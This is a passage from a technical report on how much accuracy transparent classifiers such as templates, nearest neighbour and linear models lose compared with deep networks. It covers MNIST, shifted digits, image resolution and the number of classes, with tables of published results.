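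| Step | Variation it removes | Variation it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating one digit in black and white | surrounding writing, paper texture, lighting | stray marks |
| Shrinking to a 20 by 20 box | size of the handwriting | slant, proportions, stroke thickness |
| Centring by mass | position on the form | position of each stroke within the digit |

A digit fills at most 400 of an image's 784 pixels, so at least 384 are always blank. Much of the test set is also easy, because nearly half of its 10,000 images come from 48 Census Bureau employees, whose neat digits cause few of the errors.

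A small mistake in the centring shows how much position matters. A rounding error puts the average centre of mass half a pixel away from the middle of the image. According to *Cold Case*, training on correctly centred digits gives substantially worse results on the standard test set, which still has the error.

### How little a classifier needs

*Non-neural MNIST benchmarks* (2015) reports a programmer's results with basic methods. The simplest averages all the training images of each digit and uses the ten averages as templates. It scales each new image and the templates to the same overall brightness, then gives the image the label of the template it matches best. Without that scaling, templates with more ink have an advantage, and accuracy drops from 82% to about 60%.

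The next method uses principal components, the main directions in which a set of images varies. For each digit, it finds 30 such directions, which might capture a change in slant or width. It then rebuilds a new image using only each digit's average and 30 directions in turn, and chooses the digit that gives the smallest error. This works because a 3 is easier to rebuild from the ways 3s vary than from the ways 7s vary.

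| Method | MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ten average images | 82.4% |
| 30 principal components per digit | 94.6% |
| Nearest neighbour on raw pixels | 96.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours on 30 shared principal components | 97.4% |
| The same programmer's best neural network | 98.1% |

The neural network is almost 16 points more accurate than the average-image classifier but only 1.4 points more accurate than nearest neighbour on raw pixels. The shared components also make nearest neighbour faster, because each comparison uses 30 numbers instead of 784. The programmer's run took half a minute instead of 25 minutes.

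Removing variation in slant helps further. MNIST's makers also tested classifiers on "deslanted" digits, sliding the rows of pixels sideways until each digit's long axis was vertical. The table shows error rates from their benchmarks. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* reprints the nearest-neighbour figures from a 1999 leaderboard that Yann LeCun, one of the makers, kept on his website.

| Classifier | Error on ordinary digits | Error on deslanted digits |
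|---|---|---|
| One template per class | 12.0% | 8.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| MLP with 300 hidden units | 4.7% | 1.6% |

LeNet-5, an early CNN, had an error rate of 0.95% on the ordinary digits. The error rate of nearest neighbour was about 4 points higher on the same digits and about 1.5 points higher on deslanted ones. Deslanting is a fixed geometric correction that a person can inspect step by step, and it closes more than half of the gap.

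Even one pixel can separate some pairs of digits. Centring puts the hole of a 0 and the stroke of a 1 in the same place, so a pixel there is dark in most 0s and bright in most 1s. *Distinguishing pairs of classes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with just one pixel* (2021) tests all 45 pairs. For each pair, it fits a separate classifier to every pixel, keeps the pixel that works best on the training images, and measures its accuracy on new ones. Accuracy was 99% for 0 against 1, and at least 90% for 15 of the pairs. The lowest accuracy was 76%, for 3 against 5, where guessing would give about 50%.

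Fashion-MNIST's creators argued that one pixel distinguishes most pairs of MNIST digits "pretty well". The script behind that claim, dgrtwo's *Comparing pairs of MNIST digits based on one pixel* (2017), covers only the digits 0 to 4. In the full test of all ten digits, the claim holds only if "pretty well" can mean less than 90% accuracy.

### Can a straight boundary separate the digits?

Two classes are linearly separable if some weighted sum of the pixels is above a threshold for every image of one class and below it for every image of the other. Hajnal (2025), in *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset*, tested this property exactly. For images x with labels y of +1 or −1, he asked a solver to find weights w and a constant b such that

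y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every image.

The solver either finds such weights or proves that none exist. Such a proof is stronger evidence than a failed attempt to train a linear classifier, since longer training might have succeeded.

| Images | Pairs of digits that are separable | Digits separable from all the others together |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 38 of 45 | none |
| Test set | all 45 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 |
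| Both sets combined | 38 of 45 | none |

In the training set, no linear boundary separates the pairs 2 and 3, 2 and 8, 3 and 5, 3 and 8, 5 and 8, 4 and 9, or 7 and 9. Each of 0, 1 and 6 can be separated from any other single digit. The test set is easier to separate, partly because it is smaller. A boundary has 785 adjustable numbers, and each pair of digits has about 2,000 images in the test set, compared with about 12,000 in the training set.

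These results rule out a perfect linear classifier on the training set. If ten templates labelled every image correctly, the difference between the templates for 3 and 5 would separate all the 3s from all the 5s. Hajnal's result shows that no linear boundary does this. But a single image can make two digits inseparable, so a linear classifier can still label the vast majority of images correctly.

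Separable training data do not guarantee perfect test accuracy. Many boundaries may separate the training images of two digits, and they can classify new images between the two groups differently. For each of the 38 separable pairs, Hajnal found that at least one boundary separates the two digits across the training and test images combined. He concludes that training alone could in theory find it. But the training images do not determine which boundary it is, and an ordinary training run may produce a different one.

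### What happens when a stroke moves

Suppose a simplified digit 1 is a vertical stroke 2 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall, with pixel values of 1 on a background of 0. The template for 1 has a weight of 1 on those 40 pixels, −0.5 on the two columns to either side, where ink would suggest another digit, and 0 everywhere else.

The stroke scores 40 in its original position. If it moves one pixel to the right, one column still lies on positive weights and adds 20, while the other lies on negative weights and subtracts 10, so the score falls to 10. After two pixels, both columns lie on negative weights and the score is −20. After three pixels, one column has passed beyond the negative weights and the score is −10. A blank image would score 0, which is higher than the stroke's score after a move of two or three pixels.

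Nearest neighbour has the same problem. Suppose its stored images are this 1 and a simplified 7, which has the same stroke plus a bar at the top left, 8 pixels long and 2 pixels thick. The bar moves the 7's centre of mass to the left, so centring shifts the whole digit to the right, leaving its vertical stroke about one pixel to the right of the 1's. The table gives the L1 distance (here, the number of pixels that differ) from the moving stroke to each stored image.

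| Shift to the right | Template score for 1 | Distance to stored 1 | Distance to stored 7 | Nearest neighbour's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 40 | 0 | 52 | 1 |
| 1 pixel | 10 | 40 | 16 | 7 |
| 2 pixels | −20 | 80 | 56 | 7 |
| 3 pixels | −10 | 80 | 96 | 1 |

A one-pixel shift is enough to change the label from 1 to 7. At three pixels the label is right again, but only because the stroke has also moved past the 7's stroke. Centring would return all four versions to the same position, with a score of 40 and a distance of 0.

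Real classifiers tolerate small shifts better than this. A template that averages thousands of handwritten 1s is blurred, so its score falls more gradually as the digit moves, and nearest neighbour compares the digit with thousands of stored 1s in slightly different positions.

### Accuracy on shifted digits

PyImageSearch shifted 2,000 MNIST test digits by one pixel in each of four directions, and accuracy fell from 93% to 88%. The classifier applied a linear model to features that a small neural network had learned from the pixels, so it was not a pure template model. The training sample was also small, so the result is only a rough guide to the effect of shifting digits.

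Larger changes reduce accuracy far more. *Convolve and Conquer* (2023) trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on ordinary centred digits and tested it on affNIST, a set of MNIST digits on a larger canvas with random shifts and other geometric distortions. Accuracy was 14%, only slightly better than guessing. The researchers attribute this mainly to the shifts.

They then replaced the distance measure with one that tolerates shifts. It calculates the filter that would turn one image into the other. If one image is a shifted copy of the other, the filter is a single sharp spike whose position gives the size and direction of the shift. The new measure depends only on the spike's sharpness, not its position. With the same training digits, accuracy rose to 61%, still far below the 97% on centred digits. The remaining distortions may explain part of the shortfall.

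In this experiment, the classifier never saw a shifted digit during training. Adding shifted copies to the stored images should help nearest neighbour, though it requires many more comparisons. For a linear classifier, adding them can reduce accuracy. *Learning from Few Samples* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) analysed a training set with every possible shift of every image, where pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite one. Each part of a digit then appears at every position equally often, so a linear classifier can tell digits apart only by their average brightness, which reflects how much ink they contain.

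In one example, each image has two pixels. One class contains (1, 2) and the other (5, 2). Shifting the images adds (2, 1) to the first class and (2, 5) to the second. The best straight boundary is then the line where the two pixels add up to 5, which separates the classes only because one is brighter than the other.

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing two images at every relative shift and keeping the highest similarity. This gives an explicit formula for shift tolerance that a fixed-kernel machine can use. Their full method also compares small neighbourhoods of pixels and stacks several layers of these comparisons. With 100 training digits from MNIST, it reached 81.55% accuracy, against 68.33% for a CNN trained without shifted copies. With 500 digits, the gap narrowed, with 93.11% for their method and 91.33% for the CNN. A transparent formula can therefore beat a CNN when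 training data are scarce, even on digits already centred.

### Ceiling compression

When every classifier scores above 90%, large differences in ability look small, an effect that we call ceiling compression.

In *LILogic Net* (2025), for example, Fojcik, Zioma and Armaitis trained logic-gate networks that learn their wiring as well as the rule for each gate. One with only 8,000 gates scored 98.45% on MNIST, 0.9 points below the best logic-gate network. On CIFAR-10, one with 256,000 gates scored 60.98%, about 25 points below the best. The next table compares these differences on other scales.

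| Best logic-gate network against *LILogic Net* | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 0.9 | 25.3 |
| Error ratio | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Log-odds difference | 0.88 | 1.39 |

The difference is 28 times as large on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST in percentage points, but only about 1.6 times as large in log-odds. Most of the apparent growth comes from MNIST accuracies being close to 100%, which leaves little room for a difference. The comparison is rough, because the networks vary in size and the best one on CIFAR-10 used edge detectors and a neural-network teacher.

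Small differences in accuracy on MNIST can be statistically significant. *Cold Case* recommends comparing two classifiers on the same images and counting only those that only one gets right. If the first misses four digits that the second gets right, and the reverse never happens, we can be 95% confident that the first is worse, although their accuracies differ by only 0.04 percentage points. The test can show which classifier is better on such digits, but not how far apart the two would be on a harder dataset.

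### MNIST-1D, a dataset without the ceiling

In *Scaling Down Deep Learning with MNIST-1D*, Greydanus and Kobak (2020) built a small dataset on which these models' accuracies differ more than they do on MNIST. Each example is a line of 40 numbers instead of a picture. They started from ten hand-made patterns, each of 12 numbers, that look roughly like the digits 0 to 9 when plotted. To make an example, they add 36 to 60 zeros to the end of a pattern and shift it by up to 48 places, wrapping numbers that fall off one end around to the other. They then rescale it, add noise and a slope, smooth the result and shrink it to 40 numbers. The standard dataset has 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples.

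As a control, the 40 positions were also shuffled in the same way for every example. This keeps all the information but separates neighbouring numbers.

| Classifier | MNIST | MNIST-1D | MNIST-1D, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (logistic regression) | 94% | 32% | 32% |
| MLP | over 99% | 68% | 68% |
| CNN | over 99% | 94% | 56% |
| Human expert | over 99% | 96% | about 30% |

The CNN leads the linear classifier by about 5 points on MNIST and by 62 on MNIST-1D. The MLP and the CNN are both above 99% on MNIST, but 26 points apart on MNIST-1D. Both networks fitted every training example, so the MLP's lower score reflects poor generalisation.

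Shuffling the numbers does not affect the linear classifier or the MLP, because neither uses their order. The CNN loses 38 points and falls below the MLP, so its advantage on unshuffled data must come from patterns among neighbouring numbers. The human expert, who was one of the authors, loses even more.

Greydanus and Kobak also drew a map of each dataset that places similar examples close together. MNIST's digits form ten clear clusters, which helps explain why nearest neighbour works so well on them. The map of MNIST-1D has few clusters, so the closest stored example often belongs to another class. Greydanus and Kobak note that photographs such as those in CIFAR-10 have the same problem.

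Random shifts probably cause much of the linear classifier's 62-point drop, since a template can match a pattern only in a fixed place. But MNIST-1D also has more noise than MNIST and a fifteenth as many training examples, and these scores do not show how much each change contributes.

### Fashion-MNIST and Kuzushiji-MNIST

The accuracy gap can be larger on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST, at up to 7 points. It is not necessarily larger in practice, though. In tests by Rüttgers and colleagues, a small CNN did worse on Fashion-MNIST than their logic-gate network.

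Fashion-MNIST is easier than MNIST for most pairs of classes by the single-pixel test. One pixel gives at least 90% accuracy on 33 of its 45 pairs, more than twice as many as on MNIST. Trousers and trainers, for instance, have such different outlines that one pixel separates them with 99% accuracy. The difficulty comes from a few pairs of similar garments. The hardest is coat against shirt, at 67%, 9 points below MNIST's hardest pair. Like MNIST, the dataset shows single objects on blank backgrounds, so it barely tests whether a classifier can cope with shifts or clutter.

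Kuzushiji-MNIST replaces the digits with cursive Japanese characters in ten classes. Evidence on how well average images work for it comes from Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*. They trained MLPs on images in which they had replaced a random share p of the pixels with noise, and tested them on clean images. For very wide networks and heavy noise, they proved that the score for class i is approximately

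constant + random error + B(1 − p) x·(mᵢ − m),

where x is the test image, mᵢ the average clean image of the class, m the average of all clean images, and B a constant that is the same for every class. The noise differs from image to image and largely cancels out over thousands of them, while the class average remains. The network then behaves much like a set of ten average-image templates.

With three quarters of the pixels replaced by noise, the MLPs still scored about 80–90% on MNIST and 70–80% on both Fashion-MNIST and Kuzushiji-MNIST. Average images therefore seem to carry somewhat less information about the clothes and the Japanese characters than about the digits. The evidence is indirect, because the networks came close to the average-image rule only when about 90% of the pixels were noise. The drop of about ten points is still much smaller than the 62 points that the linear classifier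 loses on MNIST-1D.

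## Does higher image resolution widen the gap?

Transparent classifiers do worse on the datasets with larger images. Extra pixels may make the task harder for them, or those datasets may be harder for other reasons, such as having more classes. There is little evidence that extra pixels alone lower their accuracy, except when training images are scarce. Higher resolution probably still widens the gap, mainly because deep networks gain from fine detail that transparent classifiers barely use.

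### Training images per pixel value

People usually argue that higher resolution hurts accuracy because each pixel value adds something to learn, so larger images need more training examples. The table shows the number of training images divided by the number of values in each image, for the whole dataset and for an average class. The last column repeats the highest accuracies of transparent classifiers from the earlier comparison.

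| Dataset | Values per image | Training images per value | Images per class, per value | Best transparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 77 | 7.7 | 99.35% |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 24 | 2.4 | 77.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 16 | 1.6 | 86.29% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 16 | 0.16 | 52.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12,288 | 8.1 | 0.04 | 13.35% |
| ImageNet-32 | 3,072 | 417 | 0.42 | 6.15% |
| ImageNet, cropped | 150,528 | 8.5 | 0.009 | no score |

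ImageNet-32 has by far the most training images per input value, yet the lowest accuracy. Its images are the same size as CIFAR-10's, and it has about 26 times as many. Neither image size nor a shortage of training images per input value can explain why accuracy falls from 86% on CIFAR-10 to 6% on ImageNet-32.

The number of training images per class may matter more than the total, because a linear classifier learns a separate template for each class. ImageNet-32 has fewer images per class than CIFAR-10 but more than CIFAR-100, where the best transparent classifier is right about half the time.

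### How many images a linear rule can memorise

There is a mathematical reason to expect trouble when images are few and pixels many. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, studied rules that answer yes if a weighted sum of the inputs is positive and no if it is negative. N points can have 2ᴺ different sets of yes-or-no labels. If no d of the points are linearly dependent, a rule with d weights can reproduce exactly

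C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

of them. Take four points at the corners of a square. A straight line in the plane has three weights, one for each coordinate and a constant, so the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. The two failures are those in which opposite corners share a label. With six points, no three of them on one line, it gives 32 of 64, exactly half.

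For any d, a linear rule can fit exactly half of the possible labellings when N = 2d. When d is large, it can fit almost every labelling of slightly fewer than 2d points but almost none of slightly more. Cover therefore gave the capacity of a linear rule as two random patterns per weight, which confirmed a conjecture J. Koford had drawn from experiments.

A linear rule for full-size ImageNet pictures has 150,529 weights, including the constant, so it can fit about 301,000 images with random yes-or-no labels. Two hundred ImageNet classes have about 256,000 training images. If someone shuffled all their labels and then divided the 200 classes into two groups of 100, a linear rule that puts every training image in its assigned group would almost certainly exist. Eight such divisions are enough to identify the class, because eight yes-or-no answers have 256 combinations. Eight linear rules could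 therefore reproduce all 256,000 shuffled labels, but they would be right on only 0.5% of new images, the same as random guessing.

Shrinking the images to 32 by 32 pixels removes most of a linear rule's ability to memorise them. Its capacity drops to about 6,100 images, fewer than five ImageNet classes contain.

Cover also considered new points, whose labels are ambiguous if some of the rules that fit the training points give a yes and others give a no. With random labels and many weights, nearly all new points are ambiguous until there are two training points per weight. Above that ratio, the counting formula implies that the ambiguous share is about 1/(r − 1), where r is the number of training points per weight. This share is 13% for all of full-size ImageNet and 0.2% for ImageNet-32.

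Real images should be easier than this, because pictures of one class tend to resemble each other and many training methods place the boundary midway between the classes. Cover left out both effects. Photographs also vary in far fewer independent directions than they have pixels, so memorising them might require extremely large weights.

Any rule that worked on the smaller image is also available at higher resolution. If each pixel becomes a block of four, a linear classifier can give each of the four a quarter of the old weight and produce the same score as on the smaller image. The best possible fit to the training images therefore cannot get worse as resolution rises. Any loss of accuracy must come from training that produces a worse rule, for example by fitting accidental details.

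### How much information survives shrinking?

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained Wide ResNets, a type of deep CNN, on all 1,000 ImageNet classes at three image sizes, adding or removing a group of layers to suit each size. Their largest networks correctly identified 40% of images at 16 by 16 pixels, 59% at 32 by 32 and 68% at 64 by 64. These networks differ in size, so the next table groups their results by the number of adjustable parameters.

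| Parameters | 16 × 16 pixels | 32 × 32 pixels | 64 × 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.4 million | 23.0% | 32.0% | 37.7% |
| 1.6–2.3 million | 33.4% | 43.1% | 50.2% |
| 6–10 million | 40.1% | 54.6% | 60.5% |
| about 37 million | not tested | 59.0% | 67.7% |

Deep networks gain 9 to 15 percentage points of accuracy from the first doubling of resolution and 6 to 9 from the second. But even the smallest images retain a lot of information. A colour image of 16 by 16 pixels contains 768 numbers, slightly fewer than an MNIST digit, yet a deep network can pick the right one of 1,000 classes 40% of the time. The best transparent classifier on ImageNet-32 uses images with four times as many numbers and is right 6% of the time. At 32 by 32 pixels, the largest network matched the accuracy that AlexNet, the CNN that won the 2012 ImageNet challenge, had reached on images with about 50 times as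 many pixels.

Using the 2017 network's 59% score as the reference, the gap on ImageNet-32 is about 53 percentage points, compared with 13 or 14 on CIFAR-10. The log-odds difference is 3.1, slightly below the lower CIFAR-10 estimate of 3.45, though a stronger network could reverse that order.

People also need few pixels to recognise a scene. In *80 million tiny images*, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman asked six participants to sort 585 colour photographs into 15 kinds of scene, such as kitchens, forests and highways. At 32 by 32 pixels they were right more than 80% of the time, only 7% below their performance at 256 by 256. Their accuracy fell quickly below 32 pixels, and a second group, who saw the pictures in grey, needed about 64. *How many pixels make an image?* (Torralba, 2009) reports that observers of 32-pixel colour scenes could name four or five of the objects with 80% accuracy. Some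 of those objects were unrecognisable when shown on their own, so people must have used the rest of the scene to identify them.

### Transparent classifiers at several sizes

Rohlfs (2022), in *Problem-dependent attention and effort in neural networks with applications to image resolution*, comes closest to testing resolution by itself. He trained a linear classifier and several CNNs, including LeNet-5 and the deeper ResNet-18, on full-size images. The linear classifier was a logistic regression on principal components of the pixels, 100 for grey images and 300 for colour ones. He then blurred the test images by shrinking them and enlarging them back to their original size, and measured accuracy.

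| Dataset and classifier | Full size | Half size | Quarter size | 4 × 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, linear | 91.5% | 91.0% | 78.4% | 47.8% |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 98.5% | 97.1% | 60.1% | 17.0% |
| SVHN, linear | 24.7% | 24.4% | 23.1% | 19.2% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 97.3% | 96.2% | 83.7% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-10, linear | 41.0% | 41.0% | 40.2% | 35.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.4% | 27.7% | 20.5% | 18.2% |

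On CIFAR-10, the linear classifier's accuracy did not drop when the images shrank to half their width and height, and it dropped by less than one point at a quarter. ResNet-18's accuracy dropped by 68 points at half size, to below that of the linear classifier.

Much of the CNNs' accuracy loss on blurred images occurs because they weren't trained on such images, so the loss doesn't show that low resolution closes the gap. Rohlfs also tested ResNeXt-101, a large CNN, on ImageNet, where its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 22.9% when he shrank the test images to 32 pixels. The Wide ResNet trained on 32-pixel images reached 59%.

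The mismatch matters much less for the linear classifier. Each pixel of the enlarged image is a weighted average of the small image's pixels, so the classifier's score is still a weighted sum of the small image's pixels. The classifier is therefore equivalent to a linear rule with 768 inputs at half size, where its accuracy is 41.0%, and to one with 192 inputs at quarter size, where its accuracy is 40.2%. Training directly on small images should produce rules that are about as accurate.

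Principal components of photographs mostly describe broad patterns of light and colour, so using 300 of them may have discarded fine detail before training began. But Rohlfs found that using more or fewer components gave similar results. The classifier was underfitting CIFAR-10, as it was only 42.1% accurate on its own training images, barely better than on new ones.

The arithmetic of pixel distances suggests that nearest neighbour should be similarly insensitive. Take a block of four pixels with values a₁ to a₄ in one image and b₁ to b₄ in another, and let ā and b̄ be their averages. Then

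Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² = 4(ā − b̄)² + Σ[(aᵢ − ā) − (bᵢ − b̄)]².

Shrinking the images by averaging keeps the first term on the right and discards the second. If the blocks are (100, 102, 98, 100) and (140, 139, 141, 140), the first term is 6,400 out of a total of 6,418. The second term is larger at edges and in fine textures, but photographs differ mostly in broad patterns. Torralba and colleagues relied on this to search 79 million images. They compared only 19 principal components per image to make a shortlist of 16,000, which contained more than 80% of the true nearest neighbours.

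Extra pixels may lower accuracy when there are very few training images. In *Image Classification on IoT Edge Devices*, Abdel Magid, Petrini and Dezfouli (2019) tested nearest neighbour, logistic regression and a support vector machine (a fixed-kernel machine) on five datasets at 17, 22 and 28 pixels. The next table gives the relative change in accuracy from 17 to 28 pixels, using 1,500 images from each of the three datasets that also appear in this report.

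| Classifier | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | −4.8% | +1.9% | −23.9% |
| Support vector machine | +2.1% | −4.1% | −14.0% |
| Logistic regression | −0.7% | −4.1% | −28.9% |

All three classifiers did clearly worse on the larger CIFAR-10 images. A colour image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2,352 values, which is more than the number of images in the experiment, so a linear rule could easily memorise all the images. That fits Cover's result, but it doesn't explain why nearest neighbour also did worse, since it has no weights to fit.

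Abdel Magid and colleagues found that higher resolution did not improve accuracy in 13 of 15 comparisons, but they used only 300 images per dataset, so the results are too coarse to show much. One of the two gains was 14.29%, which a rise from seven correct answers to eight would give. The study was mainly about energy use and included no deep network, so it shows how the accuracy of transparent classifiers changed but not how the gap did.

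### The input limit of logic-gate networks

Large images pose a specific problem for logic-gate networks because each gate has only two inputs. A gate in layer n therefore depends on at most 2ⁿ input bits, or 64 in the sixth layer. The table extends a calculation by Brändle and colleagues to larger images, assuming three brightness thresholds for each colour value.

| Input | Bits | Largest share one gate can use with six layers | Layers needed to reach every bit |
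|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey, one threshold | 784 | 8% | 10 |
| 32 × 32, colour | 9,216 | 0.7% | 14 |
| 64 × 64, colour | 36,864 | 0.17% | 16 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 451,584 | 0.014% | 19 |

No single gate can check for a combination of more than 64 bits, such as a particular shape that fills the image. But the class score adds up the outputs of many gates, which together can cover much more of the image.

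Brändle and colleagues suggest that this limit is one reason for the poor results on ImageNet-32, but their scores on smaller datasets cast doubt on how much it matters. They also trained MLPs, in which every unit can use all 9,216 bits. The best MLP scored 49.9% on CIFAR-10, against 50.9% for the standard logic-gate network, and 22.8% on CIFAR-100, against 22.5%. Full access to the image gave the MLPs essentially no advantage on either dataset, though they scored higher on ImageNet-32 with more than 100 classes.

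Adding layers lets a network reach more bits, but Brändle and colleagues warn that the training signal fades as it passes back through many layers. The very deep networks of An and colleagues avoid this by connecting every gate directly to the image, but each extra layer then adds only one bit to a chain instead of doubling the number of bits. A 100-layer chain therefore uses about 101 bits.

Convolutional logic-gate networks mostly avoid the limit. In the design by Park and colleagues, an output can depend on up to 32 bits after one stage of trees and merging, and on about a million after four. Each stage also halves the image's width and height, so a 224-pixel image would need six or seven stages, compared with four for a 32-pixel image. Park and colleagues found that extra depth did not improve accuracy on CIFAR-10 and sometimes slightly reduced it, so it is unclear whether a network with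 six or seven stages would train well.

Larger images also require more computation. With the 127 thresholds per colour that Park and colleagues use for Tiny-ImageNet, each 64-pixel image becomes 1.6 million bits, and a 224-pixel image would become 19 million. One nearest-neighbour prediction on full-size ImageNet takes about 193 billion subtractions, roughly 4,100 times as many as on MNIST. The amount of computation required may partly explain the lack of transparent scores on large images.

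### An experiment that would isolate resolution

A proper test would train and test the same models on the same images and classes at several image sizes. No published study appears to have done this with both a transparent classifier and a deep network. Rohlfs did not retrain his models for each size, Abdel Magid and colleagues did not test a deep network, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not test a transparent classifier. Park and colleagues tested one design on both 32- and 64-pixel images, but the two sets of images also differed in their subjects and classes.

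One could test the effect of resolution with existing datasets by training a linear classifier, a nearest-neighbour classifier, a logic-gate network and a CNN at several image sizes. ImageNet is available at 16, 32 and 64 pixels with the same pictures and labels, and MedMNIST, a collection of medical image datasets, also comes in several sizes. If extra pixels harm transparent classifiers, their accuracy should fall as the images grow. If their accuracy stays flat while the CNN improves, the gap widens only because of the CNN. The best deep accuracy on ImageNet rises by almost 28 points from 16 to 64 pixels, so a transparent classifier would have to gain as much to keep the gap constant. Repeating the test with fewer training images would show whether extra pixels become harmful when data are scarce, as Cover's result suggests.

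## How does the number of classes change the gap?

Adding classes lowers the accuracy of nearly every classifier and often widens the gap. On printed characters, going from 20 classes to 400 lowered a linear classifier's accuracy by 21 points and a CNN's by only one. But the effect depends heavily on how similar the added classes are to the old ones. On handwritten letters, splitting some classes in two narrowed the gap.

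### If every rival were equally hard

A classifier labels an image correctly when the true class scores higher than every other class. Suppose the true class outscores each other class with probability p, independently of the rest. With k classes there are k − 1 others, so the accuracy is p^(k−1). The table compares a classifier with p = 0.99 to a better one with p = 0.9999.

| Classes | p = 0.99 | p = 0.9999 | Gap in points | Error ratio | Log-odds difference |
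|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.0% | 99.99% | 1.0 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 91.4% | 99.9% | 8.6 | 96 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 37.0% | 99.0% | 62.0 | 64 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90.5% | 90.5 | 10.5 | 12.3 |
| 10,000 | about 0% | 36.8% | 36.8 | 1.6 | 100 |

The accuracy gap grows from 1 point to 90, even though neither classifier gets worse at telling two classes apart. It peaks at about 95 points near 460 classes and then shrinks, because the weaker classifier's accuracy is by then close to zero while the better one's keeps falling. The error ratio falls and the log-odds difference rises all the way down the table.

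### Why real accuracy falls more slowly

The true class's comparisons with the wrong classes are correlated, because some images are easier than others. The truck class outscores almost every wrong class on a clear picture of a truck but falls below many on a blurred one, so if the true class outscores one wrong class on an image, it is more likely to outscore the next. Let C be the share of all possible wrong classes that the true class outscores on a given image. If the wrong classes are drawn at random, accuracy with k classes is the average of C^(k−1) over the test images.

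Suppose 90% of images beat every rival and the other 10% beat each rival with probability 0.9. The average p is still 0.99. Accuracy is 93.9% with 10 classes, a little above the 91.4% in the table, but with 1,000 classes it is 90% instead of almost zero. As classes are added, the hard images are soon misclassified, while the easy ones are still classified correctly. *How many faces can be recognized?* (Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini, 2016) calls this pattern a "mixed exponential decay". For a given average p, accuracy never falls below p^(k−1).

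Kay and colleagues used a classifier to identify, from a brain scan, which of 1,750 photographs a person was looking at. It was right more than 75% of the time. If all photographs were equally hard, its accuracy would fall to 10% at about 14,000 photographs. Kay and colleagues estimated that this would happen at around 3 billion, though nobody could realistically check that estimate.

### Extrapolating from a few classes to many

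Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, use this idea to predict accuracy on more classes than anyone has yet collected. Their formula is

accuracy = 1 − (k − 1) ∫₀¹ D(u) u^(k−2) du,

where D(u) is the share of test images whose true class outscores at most a fraction u of the possible rivals. In the example above, D(u) is 0 below u = 0.9 and 0.1 from there up to 1. With ten classes, the formula gives 1 − 0.1 × (1 − 0.9⁹), or 93.9% again. Slavutsky and Benjamini (2020), in *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes*, proved that this formula and the average of C^(k−1) are always equal.

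D is unknown, so the method estimates it from the available classes. For each test image, it counts the rivals, R in total, that score lower than the true class. The image would be classified correctly in any smaller set of classes whose rivals all come from those R, and there are (R choose k−1) such sets with k classes. Adding these counts over all images gives the average accuracy for every smaller number of classes, without retraining. The method then builds D from a set of fixed smooth curves, weighted to match those accuracies as closely as possible, and puts the larger k into the formula.

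The formula's two main assumptions are that the classes are a random sample from one large population and that the score for a class depends only on that class's own training images. The first is doubtful for ImageNet, which includes 120 dog breeds. The second holds for average-image templates but not for logistic regression, decision trees or neural networks, which fit all the classes together.

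Zheng and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, photographs of 1,672 people and printed characters. The table gives the typical error of its predictions (the root mean square) for the first two. The simulated figures are for whichever level of difficulty gave the largest error.

| Test | Known classes | Predicted classes | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data | 500 | 1,000 | 3.2 points |
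| Simulated data | 500 | 10,000 | 9.8 points |
| Simulated data | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.9 points |
| Simulated data | 5,000 | 100,000 | 5.4 points |
| Faces | 100 | 1,672 | 11.3 points |
| Faces | 400 | 1,672 | 5.0 points |

An older method by Kay and colleagues, which smooths each image's rival scores to estimate C directly, did about twice as well on the faces. Slavutsky and Benjamini trained a small neural network that uses both the scores and the observed accuracies. It predicted accuracy on all 100 CIFAR-100 classes from a sample of 10, with an average error 18% lower than Zheng and colleagues' method and 7% lower than Kay and colleagues'. They warn that the choice of initial classes adds a lot of noise, because an unusually easy sample makes the forecast too high.

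### Printed Telugu characters

The clearest evidence that extra classes can widen the gap itself comes from the printed characters in *Telugu OCR Framework using Deep Learning* (Achanta and Hastie, 2015). Achanta and Hastie rendered about 460 Telugu symbols in fifty fonts and four styles. Each image is a single black-and-white symbol, standardised to 48 by 48 pixels, so the format and background stay the same however many classes there are.

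The next table combines results from both papers by Zheng and colleagues. The 20-class figures are from the 2016 paper. There are no 100-class results for nearest neighbours or for naive Bayes, which treats each input as separate evidence.

| Classifier | 20 classes | 100 classes | 400 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 96.4% | | 59.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 94.7% | | 60.1% |
| Logistic regression | 92.2% | 84.9% | 71.1% |
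| Linear support vector machine | 86.0% | 75.8% | 54.5% |
| CNN | 99.5% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

The CNN's lead over logistic regression roughly doubles at each step, from 7 points to 14 and then to 27.5. The error ratio rises from about 16 to 21 and the log-odds difference from 2.8 to 3.4, so the gap grows on all three measures. The CNN's lead over nearest neighbours grows even faster, from 3 points to 39.5.

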